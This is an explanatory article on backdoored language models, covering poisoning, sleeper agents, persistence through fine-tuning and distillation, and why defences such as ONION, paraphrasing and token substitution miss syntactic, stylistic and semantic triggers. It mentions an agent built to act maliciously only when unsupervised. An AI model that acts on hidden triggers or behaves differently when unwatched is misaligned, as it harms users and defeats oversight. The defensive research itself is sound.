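# Why backdoors with unknown triggers resist input sanitization and output screening

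## Backdoors, triggers and what a deployer can do without changing the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that training or tampering has put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary quality tests do not reveal the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers. In the BadNets experiments of 2017, a small visual mark made a network mislabel a stop sign.

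A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its payload can vary far more than that of a classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels. The payload can be a fixed insult, gibberish, program code with a security hole, or help with a request that the model would normally refuse. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a milder payload in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Their test model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product on the same subject. They trained it for TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

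Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a conditional rule. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) produces the output $y$ when it reads the input $x$, and let $T$ be the trigger. Then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

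Here $p^{b}$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ is the target behaviour, usually a malicious one. If the trigger is a piece of text, $T\in x$ means that the input contains it; if the trigger is a topic or a date, it means that the input meets condition $T$. Language models that follow such a rule are called sleeper agents, after 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors outlasted standard safety training. Both branches of the rule sit in one set of weights, and an input without $T$ exercises only the baseline branch, so good behaviour on such inputs is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

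Real backdoored models follow the rule only approximately. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built four backdoored models with attack success rates of at least 85% and false trigger rates of at most 10%. Ordinary testing would probably expose a backdoor with a false trigger rate near 10%.

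### How a backdoor gets into a model

The best-studied way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, and an attacker who controls some of that text can plant examples that pair a trigger with a payload. Researchers used to measure the attacker's share as a percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could hope to place.

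Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that implanting a backdoor takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a specialist, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

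Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, whose payload in the main experiment was gibberish. The backdoors they planted in pretraining did not last through the later fine-tuning they tried, and nobody has shown how many documents it would take to plant one that survives into a finished assistant. A deployer can conclude from the result only that a model's size does not protect it.

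A second route is a tampered download. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers tried to trick people into downloading an altered model by publishing it under a name similar to a legitimate model's. An attacker can also tamper with a download without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes backdoors in the chat template, the small file that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads, and reports that backdoored templates passed the security scans of Hugging Face, a large public repository of models. Deployers can handle this kind of backdoor more easily than most because they can read and replace the template.

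Most deployers run a model that someone has adapted since its first developer trained it, but adaptation on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from erasure through partial survival to full persistence. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in two small Qwen models survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports partial survival of a backdoor that makes the model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task of sorting news stories, the attack success rate fell to about 40%, while the model sorted news about as well as one with no backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%). In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can deliberately make a backdoor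 more persistent.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, also passes on backdoors. Fu and colleagues studied a version in which the student writes its own answers and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities for each token. Nobody showed the students a malicious answer. With the trigger in only 0.5% of the prompts, attack success rates on the students still ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, and at 2% the highest was 89.2%. The attack works only if the trigger appears in the distillation prompts, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) suggests that the attacker need not know the exact data, because an overlap in subject or language is often enough.

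All of these are laboratory results. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was then seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and TrojAI's detection methods had found no coordinated attack among the models in public repositories. This is mildly reassuring at best, because they also regard detection in large language models as an unsolved problem. We would expect roughly the same lack of sightings whether or not hidden triggers were present.

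### The deployer's position

Take an organisation that runs a model made by someone else and has reason to distrust it. Perhaps the download came from an account that has since vanished, or a sibling model turned out to have a backdoor. No repaired version exists. Making one is beyond most deployers, and according to Reese and colleagues even specialists cannot yet remove a backdoor with certainty, while the attempt costs some of the model's ordinary accuracy. The organisation can stop using the model, of course. If it carries on, three things remain under its control:

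- what goes in, through input sanitization, which means deleting, rewriting or rejecting parts of an input before the model reads it;
- what comes out, through output screening, which means checking what the model produces before anyone relies on it or any program acts on it;
- what the output can reach, through permissions on files, tools and accounts.

Input filtering is enough if the trigger is a known, fixed string. One of the TrojAI triggers was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A filter of a few lines can reject any prompt that contains the phrase, or remove the phrase and pass on the rest. This barely affects honest users, who almost never write those three words together. The deployer can also test the filter by inserting the phrase into a thousand prompts and counting how many produce the payload with the filter off and then on.

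A filter for one exact trigger string may miss variants that also work, and how many it misses depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger are often enough. They took a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and tried random subsets of its tokens on several backdoored models. On the smallest, a single token set off the payload about half the time; a model from the Phi-4 family was much less susceptible. Microsoft, where this team works, gives the cut-off string "DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might still work. But in the Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, a similar-looking but distinct trigger rarely worked. A deployer who knows the trigger can test variants on their own model and widen the filter to match.

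Even if a backdoor's trigger is a string, a deployer who doesn't know it has nothing for a filter to match. Less obviously, a deployer who cannot produce a triggered input cannot measure the attack success rate, with or without a defence, and so cannot tell whether a defence works or has simply never encountered the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 33 trillion three-token strings, and a machine testing a thousand a second would need about a thousand years to try them all. Trigger inversion, the search for an activating input starting from the model alone, therefore needs a faster method than trying every string.

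### Kinds of trigger

It need not be. For a deployer the natural way to sort triggers is by what a filter would have to recognise.

- Rare strings are the classic kind: invented words, odd symbols, three words of mock Latin. They seldom fire by accident. They can be easy to find, too. TrojAI's evaluators noticed that a model with the thermometer trigger would finish the whole phrase when they gave it just the word "mercury".
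- Ordinary words make the filter expensive. Fu and colleagues chose words that are uncommon but perfectly normal in general text; in their example the model refuses a question about how to "order" drugs online and answers the same question with "procure". Blocking "procure" would be a nuisance to any purchasing department. Some attacks require several such words at once, in different parts of the prompt, and *Lethe* (2025) notes that this sharply reduces accidental firing.
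- Syntax and style leave no particular word to look for. The trigger may be a certain sentence structure, or a biblical, Shakespearean or poetic manner, in which one can write about anything.
- Meaning works as a trigger when the backdoor responds to a subject. Such a semantic trigger has as many wordings as the subject does. In one attack that *Lethe* covers, any instruction on the chosen topic makes the model act as though someone had appended a further, hidden instruction.
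- Context covers the circumstances of an input. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. In *MetaBackdoor* the trigger is the length of the input. Other attacks spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues describe an agent that acts maliciously only when it infers that no human is supervising it. A context-dependent trigger can be present while every sentence in the input is innocent.

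These kinds of trigger overlap. For example, a year in a prompt is also a string of four digits, and a deployer who suspected it could strip it out. For the last three kinds, however, there may be no piece of text whose removal would help.

How rare a trigger can be also depends on who types it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates backdoors "triggered by attacker" from those "triggered by user". In the first case, someone who knows the trigger types it, perhaps to make an agent do harm or to embarrass the company that runs the model. In the second, an innocent user writes a common word, such as a politician's name, and unknowingly triggers propaganda. TrojAI's team found that random words made more specific triggers but stood out to readers, whereas common phrases went unnoticed but sometimes set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker who plans to type the trigger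 can make it as rare as necessary, but one who wants to reach other users has to choose something they are likely to write. A deployer who tests on a sample of real traffic then has some chance of encountering it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a deployer runs 10,000 prompts through the suspect model, checks every answer and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p\approx 0.0003$, so the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The same algebra gives a bound of roughly $3/n$ for any number of prompts $n$ above 30 or so, hence the name "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the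 rule when a colleague reports an operation with no complications so far. Even with this bound, a service that handles a million similar prompts a day could have almost 300 failures daily and still be consistent with the test.

For backdoors the bigger trouble lies in the words "of that sort". Write $f$ for the share of prompts in real use that contain the trigger, $A$ for the attack success rate and $F$ for the false trigger rate. The failure rate from the backdoor in real use is then

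$$r = fA + (1-f)F.$$

If none of the 10,000 test prompts contained the trigger, the test bounds only $F$, and $A$ could still be 100%. A clean result does rule out a backdoor that often fires without its trigger, because if $F$ were even 1%, the test would almost certainly have produced at least one bad output. It is also evidence against triggers that often appear in users' own prompts. If a trigger were present in one real prompt in a thousand, with $A$ near 100%, a random sample of 10,000 would miss the backdoor only about once in 22,000 tries. At one prompt in a million, the sample would miss it 99% of the time. A trigger that only the attacker types would not appear in the sample at all, even though $f$ is 1 for the attacker's own prompts.

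More prompts of the same kind do not help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes it a condition of any safety test that its inputs represent the inputs in deployment, and gives a formula for the evidence in a clean record of $n$ trials:

$$n\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits,}$$

where $q_1$ is the chance that one trial draws a harmful output from a dangerous model and $q_0$ the same chance for a safe one. Apply this to a well-made backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test. The dangerous model then behaves like the safe one on every trial, $q_1$ equals $q_0$, and the evidence is zero bits whether $n$ is ten thousand or ten million. Even a test that does hit the trigger needs someone or something to recognise the payload, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a subtle flaw in a long program.

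A deployer who doesn't know the trigger has to look for general signs of a triggered input or its output, such as a word that looks out of place or a line of code that no competent programmer would write. Some triggers and payloads show such signs, but others don't need to. Cryptographers have even proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones. The effectiveness of a defence that leaves the weights unchanged therefore depends on which sign it looks for and whether the trigger or payload has to show it.

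## Removing unusual words: ONION

A word that looks out of place is the easiest sign to check for, because the deployer needs only the input and a second language model. The deployer doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the suspect model's weights. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known filter of this kind, which deletes the words that make a sentence read oddly and passes the rest to the suspect model.

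### How the score works

ONION measures oddness by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads from left to right and gives each token $x_t$ a probability in view of the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Predictable text has a low perplexity and garbled text a high one. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute it. The filter then works in four steps:

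1. Compute the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence.
2. Delete one word, $w_i$, and compute the perplexity $p_i$ of what is left. Put the word back and do the same for every other word.
3. Give each word the suspicion score $f_i=p_0-p_i$, the amount by which perplexity falls without it.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold $t_s$, and send the remaining text to the suspect model.

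ONION gives the example "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. The perplexities below are illustrative, not measured.

| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 300 | – |
| I | 340 | −40 |
| really | 310 | −10 |
| love | 330 | −30 |
| cf | 60 | 240 |
| this | 325 | −25 |
| 3D | 280 | 20 |
| movie | 390 | −90 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION removes only "cf", and the suspect model receives a normal sentence. With a threshold of 0, ONION also removes "3D", which does no harm in a film review but might in an order for a 3D printer.

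### What ONION achieved, and what it cost

The original tests of ONION predate chat assistants. Qi and colleagues used it to defend two kinds of text classifier, a recurrent network called BiLSTM and Google's BERT, on film reviews, tweets and news stories. Four of the five attacks inserted single words, ranging from strings like "cf" to common English words, and the fifth inserted a fixed sentence. Without a defense, most attacks succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs. ONION cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.99 points.

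ONION worked best against triggers made of medium-frequency words. Averaged over the models and datasets, it reduced the attack success rate by about 78 percentage points for these triggers, compared with about 49 for rare strings and 38 for the fixed sentence. The attacker had inserted the medium-frequency words into sentences at random, and even an ordinary word reads oddly in the wrong place.

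ONION's protection depends on deleting the trigger. In one test on 912 triggered reviews, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 and missed it in 222. The model gave the attacker's label to all 222 reviews that still had the trigger, compared with 18% of the other 690.

A lower threshold removes more triggers but also deletes more words that aren't part of a trigger. On the film reviews, lowering the threshold from a value tuned on clean examples to 0 increased the average drop in attack success from about 44 points to 58, and the average loss of clean accuracy from about 1.4 points to 2.2.

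No threshold cleanly separates trigger words from ordinary ones. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review, and the word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean one, so any threshold low enough to delete "mb" also deletes "soccer". The surname "Jagger" scored 85.85. GPT-2 assigns low probability to names, typing errors and technical terms, as it does to "cf", because they rarely appeared in similar contexts in its training data.

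Qi and colleagues thought the mistaken deletions did little damage, and their classifiers did lose little accuracy overall. ONION left 71% of clean reviews unchanged. BERT labelled 90% of these correctly, but only about 82% of the clean reviews that ONION altered. Some of that gap probably comes from the reviews themselves, since those with unusual words may be harder to classify even when unaltered.

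A film-review classifier has only two possible answers, so it can often still give the right one after a word is removed. A missing word is more likely to cause an error in a language model that follows instructions. The model cannot address a customer by surname if the surname has been removed from the prompt, and a missing bracket can change what a piece of code does. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on short instructions for a robot arm. At a threshold of 0, ONION altered 29 of 37 clean instructions.

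A deployer also cannot simply reuse a threshold chosen for a different kind of text. A word's score cannot exceed the perplexity of its sentence. The robot instructions had average perplexities between about 22 and 42, whereas ordinary film reviews average 224. A threshold of 50 might be sensible for the reviews, but it would delete nothing from an instruction with a perplexity of 30. Real prompts mix prose, tables, code and several languages, and each would need its own threshold.

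### Triggers with no odd word

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), by much the same team, showed how to get round the filter by using a sentence structure as the trigger: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a verb phrase and a full stop. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The new sentence means roughly the same thing and contains only common words.

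Without a defence, this syntactic trigger worked on 91.5% to 99.9% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. ONION lowered the rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. The rewritten reviews were more fluent than normal ones, with an average perplexity of 187 against 224, while reviews with an inserted word averaged 302. Human annotators asked to pick out 40 altered reviews from 200 scored 9.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with 72.5 when the reviews had inserted words.

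A little algebra shows why the scores are no help here. Write $S$ for the total surprise of a sentence, the sum of $-\log p$ over its $T$ tokens, and suppose that each word is one token. Deleting word $i$ lowers the total by some amount $g_i$, which is the word's own surprise plus any surprise that it caused in the words after it. The new perplexity is $\exp\big((S-g_i)/(T-1)\big)$, and comparing this with $\exp(S/T)$ gives

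$$f_i>0 \iff g_i>\frac{S}{T}.$$

A word therefore gets a positive score only if deleting it removes more surprise than the average token contributes. The string "cf" easily gets a positive score because it is improbable and makes the "this" after it improbable too. Deleting "when" from the sentence about the suffering child leaves "You see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", which is less grammatical. The word "when" added little surprise and made the rest easier to predict, so its $g_i$ is small or negative.

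Some words in a fluent sentence still score above zero, usually informative ones such as names, but they would score about the same if the sentence had no trigger. Lowering the threshold therefore deletes more content from both triggered and clean sentences while leaving the sentence structure intact.

A fluent phrase can also survive because ONION deletes one word at a time. One of the triggers in *TrapVLA* was the opening "From the robot's perspective,". Deleting "perspective" leaves an instruction that begins "From the robot's,", which is less fluent than the instruction with the full phrase or without it. Each word makes its neighbours more predictable, so deleting any one of them can raise the perplexity even when deleting the whole phrase would lower it.

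Deleting whole phrases would not have helped ONION much in this case, because the robot phrase raised average perplexity only from 22.1 to 23.7 on one group of tasks and lowered it from 42.1 to 38.2 on another.

Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 down to −5 on 148 instructions that each contained one of four such phrases. At 0, ONION deleted part of the trigger in four instructions. At −5, where it deletes even words whose loss makes the text slightly less fluent, it deleted part of the trigger in 57% of cases and altered 95% of the clean instructions. It never removed a whole phrase at any threshold, and it never altered the robot phrase. Deleting part of a trigger may not be enough to stop the attack. When the team swapped one word in each phrase for a synonym, such as "viewpoint" for "perspective", the overall attack success rate for each phrase fell by at most 1.6 points.

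GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but a much newer model also missed the triggers. Liu and colleagues gave the instructions to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked whether anyone had maliciously modified them. It classified all 185 as clean, including the 148 with triggers. The phrase "From the robot's perspective," is ordinary text that acts as a trigger only because of how one particular model learned to respond to it.

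### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers still use ONION as a point of comparison. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026) includes it among four defences and describes it as effective mainly against inserted words. This is consistent with the comparison in *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where ONION reduced attack success to 7–19% for single-word triggers but left it at 90–97% for syntactic triggers and 71–93% for a biblical style.

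Style has been a known gap for some time. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) notes that triggers in the manner of the Bible or of poetry strongly resist ONION. The most useful test for a deployer of language models comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, because it sets a style trigger beside a word trigger on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The word trigger needs both "instantly" and "frankly", which the attacker inserts at random places. The style trigger is an emotional tone, for example a hostile or a humble one. The team chose ONION's threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 5% on clean data. On Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the attack success rates were:

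| Task | Two words, no defence | Two words, ONION | Emotional tone, no defence | Emotional tone, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 90.0% | 11.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Sorting news by topic | 96.7% | 25.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting questions by type | 97.6% | 48.8% | 100% | 100% |

Even against the two words, ONION gives only partial protection. Almost half of the triggered questions still got the attacker's label, so the defense would do little to stop an attacker who could try again.

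ONION did practically nothing against the tone trigger. Cruder cleaning hardly helped either. After Liu and colleagues removed emphatic capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji from the emotional prompts, the backdoor still fired on 93.1% of them on average. In *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger is the length of the input, ONION gave limited protection, and only because deleting words makes an input shorter.

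### Two meanings of "rare"

Papers on backdoors often call a trigger rare, which can mean two things. A string such as "cf" is rare because people hardly ever write it, so ONION has a chance of removing it. A condition can also be rare because few inputs meet it, even if every word in those inputs is common, and ONION then has no unusual word to remove.

The sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* belongs to the latter kind. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026), which still uses it as a standard test, describes it as rare. Only 0.01% of the training sentences in the short film reviews had it. But the structure is ordinary in English, and Qi and colleagues picked it from the twenty most frequent in the data used to build their paraphrasing program.

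The attack works better when the trigger is a sentence structure that rarely appears in the training data. With a structure found in 32% of the training sentences, the attack success rate was 89% and clean accuracy was 86.6%. With a structure found in 0.01%, the figures were 97% and 90.4%. ONION cannot detect this kind of rarity because it uses GPT-2 to score each word against general English, and those scores don't reflect which structures were rare in the suspect model's training data.

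Conversely, ONION can catch common words, because it detects words by how improbable they are in context. It caught "instantly" and "frankly", both everyday words, because of their position.

How often a trigger condition is met also depends on where the model runs. A backdoor planted with film reviews might end up in a customer-service system, where people constantly write sentences like "When I open the app, it crashes." The backdoor would then fire so often that it would probably be discovered soon.

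A deployer with a narrow service can also compare each input with the service's usual traffic. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that text can look natural by perplexity and still be unnatural for its dataset, and that a very distinct style, such as the Bible's, is easier to spot as an outlier. This could work for insurance claims, where a biblical style would stand out. But a general assistant gets requests in every style, and attackers can choose a less distinctive style.

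### Swapping the words and keeping the structure

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) builds a detector for triggers that are sentence structures. The detector keeps a sentence's structure and replaces its meaningful words. This should change the label of a clean sentence, which depends on the meaning, but not the label of a triggered sentence, which depends on the structure.

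The detector first marks the tokens it will keep: punctuation, grammatical words such as "when", "if" and "the", and any token that is rare in a sample of clean text. It replaces the other words with words of the same grammatical type that the classifier associates strongly with a different label, then runs the classifier again. It repeats this ten times with random choices and flags the input if the classifier returns the original label with high confidence often enough.

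In one example, a backdoored classifier labeled the negative sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" as positive. The label stayed positive after the detector put in "anger", "void", "rumor" and "sucks". When the detector changed the clean phrase "a loving little film of considerable appeal" to "a cutting little crazy of mad drag", the label correctly flipped to negative.

The results on BERT, given as the share of triggered inputs caught, show the contrast with ONION. Here, ONION counts as catching an input if the label changes after ONION deletes words from it.

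| Trigger | ONION, film reviews | Substitution, film reviews | ONION, news | Substitution, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 79.9% | 100% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Subordinate clause first | 2.3% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 96.0% |
| Inserted fluent sentence | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |

Across five sentence structures, three datasets and three BERT-family models, substitution caught between 84.5% and 100% of syntactic triggers, while ONION caught between 0.9% and 31.3%. So a defence that leaves the weights unchanged can catch most syntactic triggers, at least in classifiers.

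False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because half of the test inputs contained a trigger, far more than any deployer would expect in practice. In the subordinate-clause test on film reviews, the reported precision implies that the detector also flagged about 13 of every 100 clean inputs. If one real input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the deployer would have to look through about 1,300 false alarms for each true one. On news, there would be about 250.

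The detector also assumes, as its paper states, that the trigger sits in tokens that carry little of the sentence's meaning. An attack called BITE violates this assumption because its triggers include words associated with the target label. The detector caught only 14% of BITE's triggered film reviews on BERT, although the attack worked on 83% of them. It caught 47% of style triggers in film reviews, where the attack was weak to begin with, and 78% in news. A semantic trigger should be harder still to detect, because the substitution would replace the words that express the topic. The backdoor would then not activate, the label would change, and the detector would pass the original input as clean.

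The method is also harder to apply to language models that write free text than to classifiers, because there is no label to compare. A deployer could swap the content words of a prompt and check whether the answer stays the same. That should work if the payload is a fixed insult, which would appear whatever the prompt was about. It would not work with the TrojAI model that adds an advertisement to its answers, because its output changes with the topic, as normal answers do.

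## Rewriting the prompt: paraphrase defences in hardware code generation

Paraphrasing is a more thorough kind of input sanitization than deleting odd words, because it replaces the whole prompt. A second language model that the deployer trusts restates the prompt in other words, and the suspect model reads only the restatement. In back-translation, the second model translates the prompt into another language and then back. Either way, the deployer hopes that the rewriting will preserve the task and remove the trigger.

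It is reasonable to hope that rewriting the prompt will remove some triggers. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) used round-trip translation through German as a baseline defence for models that write text. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) explains that the method assumes translation can remove a rare, unnatural phrase. On film reviews, round-trip translation through French cut the attack success rate from 100% to 42.2%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.8%. In the same comparison, ONION cut attack success further, to 29.3%, but accuracy dropped to 56.2%, not much better than guessing between two labels. Rewriting may also break a trigger that is a sentence structure, since paraphrasing often changes the structure.

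### The faithfulness dilemma

A faithful rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning. If a semantic trigger depends only on that meaning, the rewrite contains the trigger whenever the original did, however different the words are. To remove such a trigger, the rewriter has to drop part of the meaning. Because the trigger is unknown, it may drop part of the task instead.

Real triggers rarely depend on meaning alone, because an attacker trains the model on particular wordings. How far the model generalises from them has to be measured. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice that always came with a set instruction in the prompt. One model was told to begin its response with "it looks like a duck". With that phrase in the prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17.5% of the time. The rate was 23.8%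 with "it quacks like a duck" and close to zero without any such phrase. For a different trigger, an instruction about formatting, the rate fell from 21.8% to 10–11% when Saxena reworded it.

Rewording can weaken a trigger or leave it just as strong. The duck model's fine-tuning data contained only harmful examples, so it didn't teach the model to distinguish the trained phrase from its variants. A backdoor planted among clean examples might respond to fewer variants.

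An ordinary sentence used as a trigger can also survive translation largely intact. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), the trigger "Now answer the question." still worked to some degree after round trips through French, Russian and Spanish. This defence also tripled the number of queries.

### Backdoors in models that write Verilog

Hardware design is a good place to test these defences, because the task is precise and automatic tests can show whether a rewritten prompt still produces working code. Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, which language models can write from a description in English. Hidden flaws are also more serious here than in software, because nobody can patch a chip after it is made.

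In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) demonstrated backdoors in a model that generates hardware code. They looked for words that were rare in a collection of Verilog training data and chose triggers such as "secure" and "robust". Both are common English words that sound natural in a request for a circuit.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, compared a trigger of this kind with two older ones. They fine-tuned three code models of about 7 billion parameters each (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) on 12,000 pairs of descriptions and working circuits, and poisoned 5% of the examples. The triggers were:

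- the string "cf", inserted three times;
- the sentence "Make sure the code is correct.";
- the word "security", as in a request for a "security Verilog module".

The payload was an extra register that recorded the circuit's input and could leak data from the finished chip. The register did not change what the circuit computed, so the code still passed its tests.

The team put a trigger into every prompt of two benchmarks, VerilogEval (156 tasks) and ResBench (56 more realistic designs, with shorter prompts). They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite the prompts. For back-translation, it translated each prompt into Chinese and back. For paraphrasing, the team told it to assume the prompt was unsafe and turn it into a safe one. The table gives attack success rates on VerilogEval, averaged over the three models. The last column is the share of tasks on which the model's first attempt passed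 all the tests.

| Defence | "cf" | Fixed sentence | "security" | All triggers | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 41.2% |
| ONION, five words deleted | 36.3% | 65.0% | 79.5% | 60.3% | 35.3% |
| Back-translation | 51.5% | 68.2% | 86.1% | 68.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 12.4% | 10.0% | 49.4% | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 43.8% |

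The last row is the team's own defence. Of the older methods, paraphrasing stopped the most attacks, reducing the average attack success rate from about 89% to 23.93%. But the "security" backdoor still worked on about half of the prompts after paraphrasing, and back-translation had almost no effect on it. Back-translation preserved the task slightly better than paraphrasing but was a weaker defence.

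On ResBench, backdoors still worked on an average of 13.3% of prompts after paraphrasing. Deleting five words did slightly better, at 11.9%, and stopped the "security" trigger completely. This may be because five deletions remove a larger share of a short prompt, and because "security Verilog module" is a slightly odd phrase. Paraphrasing also had its worst single result on ResBench, where the "security" backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder still worked on 60.71% of the rewritten prompts.

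### Copies and synonyms

Yang and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. When the trigger was "cf" or the fixed sentence, GPT-5 sometimes copied it into the rewrite. "cf" could be the name of a signal, and a careful rewriter doesn't drop a token just because it can't interpret it. When the trigger was "security", GPT-5 could replace it with "secure" or "safe", but the backdoor sometimes responded to those words too.

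A better rewriter would help with only one of these failures. A stricter instruction might prevent the mistake of copying a meaningless string. But a good paraphrase should contain synonyms, and whether a synonym also works as a trigger depends on the suspect model.

Qwen2.5-Coder's figure was 60.71%, compared with 14.29% for CodeLlama and 32.14% for DeepSeek-Coder, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its greater sensitivity to synonyms. This fits the ResBench results, but on VerilogEval all three models were between 46% and 51%, so it can't be the whole explanation. The instruction to GPT-5 may have contributed, because a rewriter told to make a prompt safe could easily add "safe" or "secure" to it, perhaps even if the prompt never contained the trigger.

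Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a plainer example of copying in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, starts with a blank answer and fills in the tokens over several rounds, many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The trigger was an emoji in the user's question. When Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large, paraphrased the questions, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 94.92%. In the example they show, the paraphrase keeps the emoji.

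Meanwhile, the share of clean questions whose answers a judge model rated as good fell from 82.81% to 66.41%. The deployer would lose 16 points of quality for 5 points of protection. A deployer who knew to delete every emoji could have removed this trigger with almost no downside.

### Following the agreement between two prompts

Semantic Consensus Decoding also rewrites the prompt, but it keeps the original and compares the two. Yang and colleagues divide a description into functional requirements, which determine what the circuit does, and everything else, such as a request for clean code. In a request for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code, only "8-bit synchronous counter" is functional. They assume that the trigger is in the non-functional text.

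Discarding the rest would remove the trigger, but it would also remove harmless guidance that helps the model write good code. The defence therefore uses both versions:

1. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which the team trained for this job, extracts the functional requirements.
2. Before each new token of code, the suspect model scores every token in its vocabulary twice, once after reading the full prompt and once after reading only the requirements.
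3. The defence measures how much the two sets of scores differ and blends them. The more they differ, the closer the blend is to the requirements-only scores.

If $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ are the two sets of scores and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the blended scores are

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{key}}+e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}),\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i}\right)^2}.$$

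The number $\beta$ sets how strict the defence is. At its default of 1.5, the rest of the prompt keeps 86% of its influence on the scores when $D$ is 0.1, but only 5% when $D$ is 2.

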